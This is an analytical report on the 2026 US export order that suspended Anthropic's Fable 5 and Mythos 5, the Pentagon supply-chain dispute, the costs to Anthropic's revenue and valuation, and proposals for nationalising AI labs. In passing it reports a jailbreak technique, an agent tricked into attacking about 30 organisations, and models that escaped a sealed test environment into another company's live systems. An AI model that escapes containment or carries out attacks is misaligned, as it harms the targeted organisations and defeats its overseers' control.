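The concept is easy to apply to blueprints or source code, which the colleague can learn from and take home, but much harder to apply to a chatbot, whose users get answers and never see the model. The department's own export bureau had said in three opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software over the internet is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that its supporters think the bureau lacks that power now. The June letter treated access as an export. On that reading,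 Anthropic needed a licence for every answer Fable 5 gave to a foreign national, even one in the United States.

To obey the order by cutting off only foreign users, Anthropic would have had to identify them. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have cut off Americans abroad but not foreign students and employees in the United States. An email address or a payment card doesn't prove citizenship either.

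Business customers posed a harder problem. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that the duty covers any internal tool, automated agent or sales platform that passes requests to the model. Suppose an American insurer's claims software sends each case to Fable 5, and one of its Ohio claims handlers is Canadian. Anthropic sees only the insurer's account, so the insurer would have to check which of its staff and contractors are foreign and make sure no automatic process sent their work to the model.

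The order took effect immediately. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, and it turned both models off for everyone. With several months' notice, it might have asked business customers to verify their users' nationality and asked subscribers for a passport.

The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, who needed a licence to use the models while the company was trying to return them to sale. Such a restriction affects an AI lab more than most exporters because many AI researchers in the United States come from abroad. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted that the restriction would push Chinese-born researchers at American labs to return to China.

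### How the models came back

The government relented in two steps. On 26 June, after talks involving Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown, Lutnick sent a second letter letting "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, along with those partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. The approved organisations operate or defend critical infrastructure in the United States. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards than the public version, returned first but only to this small group that officials had vetted, while the public version remained unavailable.

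On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The German broadcaster DW reports, from a letter seen by Reuters, that he did so after Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government. Anthropic listed its promises in more detail:

- Officials get earlier access to new models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
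- Anthropic tells the government quickly about serious jailbreaks and shares the fixes for testing.
- It sets up teams for joint research and gives the government a "significant" amount of computing.
- It works with other labs towards a shared, voluntary security standard.

The third promise has a direct commercial cost, because a lab short of computing capacity could otherwise sell that capacity. None of these promises is a licence condition, since Anthropic no longer needs a licence, but the department could send another letter if it thought Anthropic had broken them.

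Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. However, Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that nobody had explained which changes or assurances persuaded officials to lift the restrictions. That leaves other labs with little guidance on how to avoid the same treatment.

Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, had meanwhile asked a judge to strike down the order, arguing that it exceeded the department's legal powers. An order that lasts 18 days can cause commercial harm and end before a court rules on it.

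### What customers lost

Few companies could have come to depend on Fable 5, which had been on sale for three days. The companies most at risk had set their software to adopt Anthropic's newest model automatically, which left their systems calling a model that was no longer available.

Customers had decent alternatives. All of Anthropic's other models stayed available. Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #173* cites an index by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, in which Opus 4.8 was the best model available during the shutdown, slightly ahead of GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 was considerably cheaper and faster. Fable 5 was substantially better than either, so losing it mostly returned customers to the quality they had been buying a week earlier. Switching could still mean work for a bank or a hospital, because its own rules or its contracts may require it to test a substitute model before using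 it.

Project Glasswing's members lost access to Mythos, which they couldn't replace so easily. Their security teams had been using it to find flaws before attackers did, and on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating access for the wider group of American and foreign partners.

Fable 5 was also a slightly worse product when it returned. The new classifier more often misclassified ordinary coding and debugging as hacking and passed the work to Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that some users found the model now refused basic biology questions. Others complained about a cap on how much of their subscription they could use on it, but Anthropic set that cap itself, and it was unrelated to the export order.

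### What the shutdown cost Anthropic

Anthropic's June announcements gave no figure for lost sales, but a rough calculation shows the likely scale. It starts from the run-rate revenue of $47 billion that Fortune reported for May:

$47 billion × 18/365 ≈ $2.3 billion of sales in 18 days

Now assume that a fifth of those sales would have come from the two withdrawn models, and that customers replaced four-fifths of that use with other Claude models at the same price:

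$2.3 billion × 1/5 × 1/5 ≈ $93 million lost

Both fractions are guesses, and the first may be high for a product in its first three weeks. The assumption about price understates the loss, because Opus costs half as much as Fable 5. If every customer paid by the token and used the same amount of text, Anthropic would also have lost half of the $371 million that moved to Opus, for a total of about $280 million. Subscribers pay a flat fee whichever model they use, so on these assumptions the loss is between the earlier estimate and $280 million. Even $280 million is about 0.6% of a year's revenue.

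FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimated the damage by running its financial model of Anthropic before and after the order. Its central forecast of annualised revenue for May 2027 stayed at $93 billion. But its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would go public before 21 May 2027 fell from about 88% to 78%, and the low end of its range for the company's later market value fell from $750 billion to $627 billion. Most of these declines reversed once the controls ended, and Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November, a few weeks earlier than FutureSearch had expected. These are one forecaster's estimates, but they agree with the arithmetic. The lost sales were small, and investors worried more about another such order, a risk that Anthropic later warned about in its prospectus.

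The damage was small mainly because the order lasted only a short time and didn't cover most of Anthropic's products. An order that covered every Claude model would have put the whole $2.3 billion at risk. In mid-June FutureSearch thought the shutdown could plausibly last until the end of January 2027. On the assumptions behind the $93 million figure, a shutdown that long would have cost about $1.2 billion and given rivals seven months to launch something better.

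### How other countries and companies responded

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, observe that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access to the models without warning and had no remedy under their contracts. Being in an allied country gave users no better claim to access than anyone else had.

Those countries can't quickly build a replacement. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier systems, and that the cost of training a leading model multiplies by two to three and a half every year. They advise smaller states to negotiate guaranteed access, pool resources with their neighbours and run open-weight models on computers in their own countries. A foreign government that can stop a company from offering a service can't switch off copies of a model that others already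 have.

In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, an open-weight model that could serve as a fallback, and a week later the British and American governments' AI testing institutes published a joint assessment of its hacking skills. Woodward and Rogoyski report that, on a simulated company network with 32 steps to a full break-in, the best American models completed an average of 28.5 steps and Kimi K3 completed 17. In a test of 41 recent browser flaws, it never managed the most severe kind of attack, which the best closed models achieved on about 20. A country that relied on Kimi K3 would have a useful tool, but one well behind the best models in the field that had prompted the June order. It would also depend on a Chinese supplier's next release instead of on Washington. How many foreign customers actually leave is mostly a question about competition.

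OpenAI changed its plans at once. On 26 June it limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It called this a short-term step towards a wider launch, which followed in July. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google began to draft a common way of scoring jailbreaks, based on four questions:

- How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond tools that are already available?
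- How many kinds of attack does it work for?
- How much effort does it take to turn into a real attack?
- How easily can someone else find it?

The Amazon technique would score very low on the first question, based on Anthropic's own tests. The companies drafting the scale would have their own products judged by it. But with a published scale, a lab would at least know what sort of flaw might get its model withdrawn.

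### The security case for stopping a release

If criminals use a model to break into a hospital, the hospital and its patients suffer most of the harm, and the lab has already been paid. A lab facing close competition therefore has a reason to release a model sooner than the public would want, even if its staff are careful. This is the basic argument for letting somebody outside the lab block a release.

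There is good evidence that the harm is real. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a 2025 campaign in which a Chinese state-sponsored group tricked Anthropic's coding agent into attacking roughly 30 organisations. The AI did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, though only a few of the intrusions succeeded. They also cite Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which found that in 18 months the best public models went from almost no progress on a simulated attack to completing more than half of it, at about £65 an attempt. A preview of Mythos found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser. Someone with that ability for a week could collect flaws that stay useful long after the model goes offline, so a government power that took months to use would come too late.

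A delay can also help defenders if they use it to repair flaws. Glasswing partners had access to Mythos two months before Fable 5 reached the public, and later attackers couldn't use any flaw the partners repaired in that time.

The case for the June order is weaker than this general case. If Anthropic's tests were right, attackers could get the same help from models that stayed on sale, while defenders lost a better tool. Officials may have feared a broader jailbreak that nobody had found yet, and Anthropic thinks somebody will probably find one eventually. That fear is reasonable, but it applies to every lab's safeguards.

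Anthropic accepts the power in principle and wants Congress to create a process for blocking unsafe releases that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The difficulty is speed. In his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. A workable law would probably let officials act within hours and then require them to show their evidence within days. The June letter let officials act that quickly but did not require them to show their evidence.

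The voluntary scheme the White House set up in June doesn't fill the gap, partly because the framework behind it is confidential. In September, a group of advocates asked President Trump to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

Government power over releases also does not prevent accidents inside the labs. In July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models, running with reduced safeguards, had got out of what it believed was a sealed test environment and reached the live systems of another company, Hugging Face. A rule about who may buy a model would not have prevented this, because it happened during testing.

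### The White House Accord and Amodei's speed limits

September's White House Accord on Super Intelligence deals more directly with what happens inside a lab. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each company is supposed to monitor its models during training and use for dangerous abilities and attempts to get into other systems. The companies also promised internal teams and outside auditors to test whether that monitoring works, and board committees to make sure the problems they find get fixed.

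The accord sets no waiting period. Trump called it morally binding, and the signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. For now the commercial cost is modest, mostly auditors and staff, unless a board holds back a launch because of an auditor's findings.

In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that labs should slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, outlines a law that would require labs to assess risks, submit to outside tests and audits, and let independent evaluators work inside the company. The government could block training that it judged too risky. The law would also slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better ones. After finishing a much stronger model, a lab would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days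 before using it to develop the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

Anthropic has adopted a weaker version on its own. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter article that draws on Reuters, reports that the company will wait 14 days and has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, which suggests that investors weren't alarmed, though one morning's trading is limited evidence.

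### What a planned delay costs

The speed limit restricts what a lab does with a new model internally, so the lab could in principle sell the model during the wait. The cost comes later, when the next model arrives late. It is smaller than the length of the wait suggests, because researchers can carry on with the older model in the meantime. If the new model would make research *s* times as fast as the old one, a wait of *w* days delays the next model by

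*w* × (1 − 1/*s*) days

If the new model makes research one and a half times as fast, a 60-day wait delays the next model by 20 days, and Anthropic's own 14-day wait delays it by less than five. If the new model made research three times as fast, the 60-day wait would delay the next one by 40 days. The rule therefore causes the longest delays when AI is speeding up its own development the most, which is what Amodei intends.

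A hold on sales is more expensive. Suppose a new model earns a lab an extra $1 billion of profit a month for six months, until a rival matches it. If only this lab has to wait, the rival still arrives on schedule, and each month of delay destroys $1 billion of profit. If every lab has to wait equally long, the rival arrives late as well. The lab still gets its six good months and the full $6 billion, only later, and loses roughly the interest on that money. At an interest rate of 10% a year:

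| Length of the hold | Cost if one lab waits | Cost to each lab if all wait |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | $1 billion | $50 million |
| 60 days | $2 billion | $100 million |
| 90 days | $3 billion | $150 million |

The figures are invented, but the ratio between the two columns depends only on the interest rate and on how long a model stays ahead. For a model that leads for half a year, waiting together costs about a twentieth as much as waiting alone. This helps explain why a lab might ask for a law instead of slowing down on its own. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that other major developers backed Amodei's September call. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the detailed November proposals have had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

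The table leaves out some harms to labs and customers. Labs have to pay for the computing they have ordered whether or not they can launch, and a lab with small cash reserves may struggle to wait 90 days even if its rivals are waiting too. Customers have to wait longer for the better model. The table also assumes that the lab knows in advance how long the hold will last. In June, Anthropic didn't know whether Fable 5 would be gone for two weeks or seven months, so it couldn't sensibly tell customers whether to wait or to rebuild their software around another model.

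The biggest weakness in the calculation is its assumption that a hold would cover all labs. An American law would bind OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but not Moonshot. If a Chinese open-weight model ends a lab's six good months, a hold on every American lab costs each of them as much as waiting alone, because the hold doesn't delay the Chinese model. Kimi K3's level in July probably left American labs enough of a lead in hacking ability to absorb a hold of a month or two. The lead is smaller for ordinary office work, where many customers already find a cheaper model good enough. Amodei's September plan accordingly included coordination with China on AI safety, while keeping American controls on exports to China.

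## How customers and investors respond when a government turns against a lab

The shutdown of Fable 5 was too short to show whether customers and investors stay with a lab after the government turns against it. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which began in early 2026 and was still in court in late November, is better evidence. In March, Anthropic told a judge how much money it could lose, and those claims can be checked against its later revenue, customer numbers and share price.

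A hostile government can hurt a lab's business by ending its own purchases, by frightening other customers (especially military contractors), and by making investors demand a higher return on the lab's shares, which lowers the price they will pay.

### How the dispute reached two courts

In January 2026 Hegseth told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, so that suppliers could not prohibit any legal use of their AI. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national-security customers but kept its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the appeals court's opinion, reports that Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave the company until the 27th to accept. Anthropic refused on the 26th.

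On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation. The law firm Cravath's newsletter, *Artificial Intelligence Industry Developments* (2026), quotes him as saying that no military contractor, supplier or partner "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". The government had previously used the designation for companies it believed to be working with adversaries such as Russia and China. Hegseth made the formal decision on 3 March, and three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

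The Pentagon had invoked two different supply-chain laws, so Anthropic filed two cases, as Lawfare explains. They went in opposite directions:

- In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government-wide ban on 26 March while the case continued, according to AI Law Wiki's *Anthropic PBC v U.S. Department of War*. In August she ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, which violates the First Amendment. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she called the government's record of its reasons "slim".
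- In Washington, an appeals panel ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one on 25 September, under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its information systems was a security risk of the kind the law covers, whether the department or a contractor put it there.

Together, the rulings appear to let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems but not punish other companies for buying it. Anthropic loses the Pentagon as a customer, but it could have lost many more if the Pentagon had been allowed to punish other buyers.

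The legal dispute is over whether a supplier can be a supply-chain risk without being hostile. Fortune (2026) noted in March that federal rules describe the danger as an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the panel had given the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that Hegseth had not provided the notice and chance to respond that Congress required.

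The Pentagon's position has some merit, because a supplier can fail an army that relies on its model out of principle as well as malice. But if refusing contract terms is enough to receive the designation, any lab that sells to the military could receive it, and companies that buy ChatGPT or Gemini would have to consider the same risk.

By 20 November, the full court had not announced whether it would take the case. Morse (2026) predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that it probably would. Morse bases this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favoured the executive, which is a short record to predict from. Anthropic entered December still fighting the Pentagon in court while carrying out the voluntary safety pledges it had made to the White House.

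### The loss of government sales

Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, told the California court that the government's actions put "hundreds of millions" of dollars of near-term revenue at risk and could cut the company's 2026 revenue by "multiple billions", according to AllMind's *Anthropic takes US government to court*. Government sales can account for only a small part of the larger figure. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) reports that government contracts bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, which is less than $470 million a year even at the May run-rate of $47 billion. The share might have been higher without the ban, but it would need to be several times higher to reach billions.

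In mid-June, the Pentagon announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models and would stop depending on one supplier, Fortune reported. A court victory for Anthropic would not reverse much of this. The Pentagon has already made the switch, and now that it has decided to spread its work among several labs, it has no reason to give Anthropic its old share back, even under friendlier leadership.

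Other labs might suffer more. SpaceX told investors in a filing that good relationships with US government agencies are critical to its business. A ban on SpaceX would hurt its rocket and satellite businesses as well as xAI's chatbot, so officials could win major concessions just by threatening one.

### Contractors and partners

Hegseth's announcement was much more dangerous to Anthropic than the loss of the Pentagon's own business. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the US military, and Anthropic relies on them for computing and sales. If they had literally obeyed the ban on "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, it would have struggled to run Claude at all.

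The formal notice was far narrower. Fortune reported in March that, according to Amodei, the notice covered only customers who used Claude as a "direct part of" their military contracts. Microsoft's lawyers concluded that the company could keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defence. The arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" because it didn't depend on any single supplier of language models.

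At a hearing the day after Anthropic sued, its lawyer Michael Mongan said that more than 100 enterprise customers had contacted the company with doubts about continuing, ArcaMax reports. A financial services company had paused talks on a $50 million contract. Mongan also asked the government to promise not to retaliate further before the next hearing. The Justice Department's lawyer replied that he was not "prepared to offer any commitments", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Tells Judge Billions at Stake If US Shuns AI Tool*. A customer considering a three-year contract that week therefore had to allow for a wider ban later, regardless of what the formal notice covered.

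Anthropic had a reason to present a bleak picture, because a company seeking an emergency order must show that it faces serious harm. Customers who call with doubts may still stay, and paused talks can resume. Rao's estimate of multiple billions also depended on how many customers would read the ban in the broadest way. He tried to account for this by weighting each customer's revenue by the chance of such a reading, but nobody could know those chances in early March.

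### Business adoption after the designation

The best public evidence on whether customers left comes from Ramp, a company that provides corporate cards and handles invoices. Its monthly AI Index uses actual payments, rather than survey answers, to measure the share of Ramp's business customers that pay for each lab's AI products. The index covers more than 50,000 businesses, all in the United States (VentureBeat, 2026).

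| Month | Businesses paying Anthropic | Businesses paying OpenAI | OpenAI's lead (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 14.3% | 35.8% | 21.5 |
| December 2025 | 16.7% | 36.8% | 20.1 |
| January 2026 | 19.5% | 35.9% | 16.4 |
| February 2026 | – | – | 11 |
| March 2026 | 30.6% | 35.2% | 4.6 |
| April 2026 | 34.4% | 32.3% | −2.1 |

The figures come from four of Ramp's monthly reports: *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* (2025), *Anthropic's breakout month*, *What drives AI adoption?* and *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*. March, the month of the formal designation, was Anthropic's best month for new business customers. Ramp concluded that businesses had "shrugged it off" and that the government's threat had lost much of its credibility.

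The rise shows that the designation didn't cause a mass departure among these businesses, but not that it helped. OpenAI's lead had already shrunk by 5.4 points in February, and the president's order came on the second-to-last day of that month. The lead shrank by another 6.4 points in March and 6.7 in April. Those gains look like a continuation of growth that was already speeding up, and the March gain might have been larger without the dispute.

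Anthropic was also growing for ordinary commercial reasons, including Claude Code. The publicity may have brought in some customers who had barely heard of Claude or who liked Anthropic's stand, but Ramp's figures don't distinguish them from customers who simply wanted the product. The full threat was also brief, because Judge Lin blocked the government-wide ban 27 days after Trump announced it. A company that waited a month before cutting off Claude no longer had to do so.

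The index would miss some of the harm that was most likely. It counts a business as a customer however much it pays Anthropic, so a bank that halved its contract would not change the figures. It also covers only businesses that use Ramp, a young expense-management company. Those are less likely to include a large defence contractor with its own purchasing department, which would have had the most to fear from Hegseth's order.

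Between January and April, the share of businesses paying for any AI rose by 3.8 points, from 46.8% to 50.6%. The share paying Anthropic rose by 14.9 points, and the share paying OpenAI fell by 3.6. Most of Anthropic's new customers must therefore have been paying for AI already, and most of the gain can't have come from businesses that dropped OpenAI. Many probably added Claude to the AI products they already used.

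A business with two suppliers takes little risk by buying from a lab in political trouble, because it can move its work to the other supplier if the government acts. That may be one reason the designation did so little damage. Having a second supplier would also make it easier for customers to leave suddenly if a later order were broader and no court blocked it.

Adoption is only part of commercial strength. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reported the April figures but also noted that Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, had published a list of reasons for remaining bearish on Anthropic.

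### Revenue grew, but some losses may be real

Anthropic's revenue grew rapidly after the designation, more than quadrupling between February, the month of the ban, and July. Dujmovic, in *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*, puts run-rate revenue at about $9 billion at the end of 2025 and more than $65 billion in July. Particle News gives roughly $14 billion for February.

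This growth doesn't disprove Rao's claim, which was about how much higher revenue would otherwise have been. Suppose Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, as it reported, and then simply held July's rate for the rest of the year:

$16.3 billion + ½ × $65 billion ≈ $48.8 billion

A loss of $3 billion would be about 6% of that. A company growing this quickly could lose 6% of its sales to customers' political fears without outsiders noticing.

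The wording of the prospectus suggests that the losses were smaller than Rao had feared. Anthropic wrote that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" because of the government's actions, Business Standard reported in October. Investors can sue a company that describes harm it has already suffered as only a possibility, so lawyers use "may" carefully in such documents. If the designation had cost Anthropic billions by then, that wording would have been risky.

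Particle News reports that Anthropic was also short of computing power because of high demand, and that it rented a large data centre tied to Elon Musk's operations. A lab that is short of capacity can resell whatever a frightened customer gives up, so it loses little revenue in the short run. A lab with idle computers would lose all the revenue from the contract and still have to pay for the machines. Anthropic's experience in 2026 is therefore a poor guide to how the same designation would affect a lab when demand is weak.

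### How political risk lowers a valuation

The harm to a lab's valuation could be larger than any loss of sales. A standard formula for a company whose profits grow at a steady rate is

*V* = *C* / (*r* − *g*)

where *V* is the company's value, *C* is next year's profit, *r* is the yearly return investors require and *g* is the growth rate. If investors require 10% and expect growth of 6%, the company is worth 25 times next year's profit.

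Now suppose there is a 5% chance each year of government action that destroys a fifth of the company's value. The average loss is 1% a year, so investors need an 11% return to end up where they were before. The company is then worth 20 times next year's profit, 20% less than before. A company otherwise worth $1.5 trillion would lose $300 billion, more than 600 times the $470 million ceiling on yearly government sales. These odds are invented, and the formula is too simple for a company growing as fast as Anthropic, but a small yearly risk can cost shareholders far more than the contracts in dispute.

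In his declaration, Rao also raised this kind of harm, citing what a major investor had told him after Trump and Hegseth posted about the company. Investors disagreed about what Anthropic should do, and Mathews (2026), in *Anthropic’s investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*, reported in March that some held opposite views of the dispute. Such disagreement gives a government another way to apply pressure, because shareholders worried about their money may push a lab to settle a case it could win. Anthropic's investors had little formal power to do this because the trust and the founders control most votes.

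The June order made political risk a concern for the whole industry. The Miami Herald's *Anthropic ban forces investor rethink of political risk* described the order as a wake-up call about the threat government intervention poses to AI companies' earnings.

Semafor thought Anthropic's conflicts with Washington could make its share sale difficult. Most of them had improved the company's reputation among the engineers it wanted to recruit, but investors also wanted to know that it could get along with the government.

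### What Anthropic warned investors about

Anthropic described these risks to investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), made public on 26 October. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counted about 94 pages of risks in the roughly 300-page filing. Anthropic warned of "significant reputational harm" from the Pentagon dispute, however the court cases end. It also warned that customers might delay buying, decide against it, or demand extra protection in their contracts.

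Customers' demands for extra protection are easy to overlook because they don't show up as lost sales. A hospital group might insist on the right to cancel without penalty if the government restricts Claude, or on a refund for any week the model is unavailable. Anthropic would keep the customer but take on a risk that the customer used to bear.

Most companies that warn about Washington are worried about losing it as a customer, as SpaceX is. Anthropic's warnings go further. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that the company told investors its views on AI safety could lead to:

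- investigations, or rules that officials enforce against Anthropic but not against similar rivals;
- worse treatment in government contracts;
- worse treatment in visa decisions for its staff.

The filing also lists existing disputes and risks: the supply-chain case, a possible return of the June export controls, an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission, and antitrust scrutiny of Anthropic's deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the chip company Broadcom. Anthropic expects to keep backing political groups and speaking publicly about AI policy, so investors who buy its shares accept the risk of further trouble with the government.

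Accounts of the filing differ on nationalisation. Nolan lists "possible nationalization" among its political risks. Porcaro, writing two weeks later, thought the filing might leave out the danger that the government would seize control of the company at a low price. Both could be right if Anthropic mentions nationalisation in general terms without discussing how little the government might pay. A prospectus is weak evidence of how likely an event is, because companies list remote dangers, including human extinction in this case, to protect themselves from lawsuits.

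### Does the share price include a discount?

Anthropic's shares have traded on Nasdaq since 19 November. The company and its selling shareholders raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The shares sold for $83 in the offering and opened at $111.50, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026). They closed just above $97, 17% above the offering price, while US share indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). The broker Needham started its coverage with a price target of $150 (Dina, *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'*, 2026).

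Investors were clearly willing to own a company in open conflict with the Pentagon, but it is much harder to tell whether they paid less because of the conflict. One rough method is to compare the ratio of Anthropic's value to its revenue before and after the designation. Kalkine reports a valuation of $380 billion in a funding round a few weeks earlier, Particle News reports about $965 billion in a late May round, and Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) gives the value at the start of trading.

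| Date | Valuation | Run-rate revenue | Valuation divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026, before the ban | $380 billion | about $14 billion | 27 |
| Late May 2026 | about $965 billion | $47 billion | 21 |
| November 2026, share offering | $1.5 trillion | over $65 billion (July) | 23 or less |

Investors paid $27 for each dollar of Anthropic's yearly revenue before the ban and $21 three months after it. If they had still paid $27 in May, the company would have been worth about $1.3 trillion, over $300 billion more than it was. Political risk could explain part of the drop, but investors also usually pay less per dollar of revenue as a company grows, because it can't keep tripling its sales every quarter. Anthropic's huge computing commitments give them another reason for caution. Political risk could therefore have lowered the May valuation by anywhere from nothing to most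 of that $300 billion.

A comparison with a similar company that had no trouble with Washington would be more convincing, but investors can't buy shares in such a company on its own. OpenAI's shares don't trade publicly, Google DeepMind is a small part of what Alphabet's shareholders own, and SpaceX's share price depends on far more than xAI.

The best test will be how the share price reacts to political news. Suppose that just before the appeals court rules, investors think Anthropic has an even chance of winning, and the shares rise 3% on a win after adjusting for the market's overall movement. A loss would then have lowered them by about 3%, so the difference between winning and losing was worth around 6% of the company. At the first day's closing price, which valued Anthropic at roughly $1.75 trillion, 6% is about $105 billion. The Pentagon's business could never be worth that much to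 Anthropic, so a move of that size would mean investors mainly feared what the government might do next.

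## What a full takeover would do to chatbots and business services

In a full takeover, government officials would choose a lab's products and prices. Anthropic kept making those choices itself throughout its disputes with the US government in 2026, and it could argue for its customers in public and in court. No government has yet taken over a frontier lab, so any estimate of the likely effect on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini has to rely on proposals and existing law on public services.

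Three proposals differ enough that their effects on users should be considered separately. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast a secret national project in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario from 2025, describes something similar happening to a fictional company called OpenBrain. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders want a public service. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) describes a partnership of the United States, its allies and the AI companies.

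| | Secret national project | Public service | Allied partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the consumer service | Private companies, with the models and chips the project can spare | A federal agency designs the products; local or regional utilities run the computers | The partnership, or a licensed operator in each country |
| When the public gets a new model | After the danger has passed, or earlier in a weaker version | When the agency and Congress decide | After joint testing, as each stage of the project succeeds |
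| Who pays | Taxpayers for the research, users for the older products | Taxpayers and ratepayers | Member states, companies and users |
| Who goes without | Everyone outside the project, for the best models | People who can't afford the rates, unless Congress subsidises them | Rival states, and possibly poorer countries outside the partnership |

Only the public service requires the state to own the labs. In the other two, companies could keep their shareholders while officials made the main decisions about frontier models.

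### A secret project with a public leftover

Aschenbrenner expects the leading labs to merge more or less "voluntarily" by 2027 or 2028, Congress to spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. The labs' relationship with the Pentagon might resemble that of Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He doesn't say who would serve chatbot users. The project would "use every GPU we can find" (GPUs are the chips that train and run most models), and companies would return to civilian products once "the initial peril has passed".

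Aschenbrenner's precedents are nuclear power and the jet airliner, which grew out of military work and took more than a decade to reach the public. Physicists achieved the first chain reaction in 1942, and the first full-scale American nuclear power station opened in 1957. Boeing's B-47 bomber first flew in 1947, and its 707 airliner began carrying passengers in 1958. Aschenbrenner thinks advanced AI would speed everything up, so the wait could be far shorter, but he offers no test for deciding that the peril is over. Even a two-year wait would leave ChatGPT's users with a model several generations old.

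The public does better in AI 2027. In early 2027, OpenBrain keeps its best models for its own research. In July it releases Agent-3-mini, which is weaker than the Agent-3 it finished in March but ten times cheaper to run, and businesses love it. OpenBrain releases it because trailing American companies have just put out strong models. But the White House in the story draws up a plan to take those companies' data centres and give them to OpenBrain. Carrying out the plan would remove that competition, which is OpenBrain's main reason to release anything to the public.

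In September of the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain has a much stronger model, Agent-4, which the public learns about only through a leak. The government then puts its own people on a joint committee that manages the company, but OpenBrain stays private. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by one of the scenario's co-authors, says the team didn't predict full nationalisation and expected AI companies to end up in the same category as uranium miners.

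*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) opposes a national project but counts limited proliferation among the project's advantages, since fewer terrorists would get hold of a dangerous model. This design would also keep the model from most software companies. A firm with a defence contract might get access, and it would be hard to stop that firm from using the model, or what it learned from the model, against commercial rivals.

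Aschenbrenner's political forecasts have so far been slower to come true than his technical ones. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach checked the forecasts in May 2026 and found no merger, no trillions from Congress and no coalition of democracies, though some of the deadlines are in 2028 or later.

### A federal agency and local AI utilities

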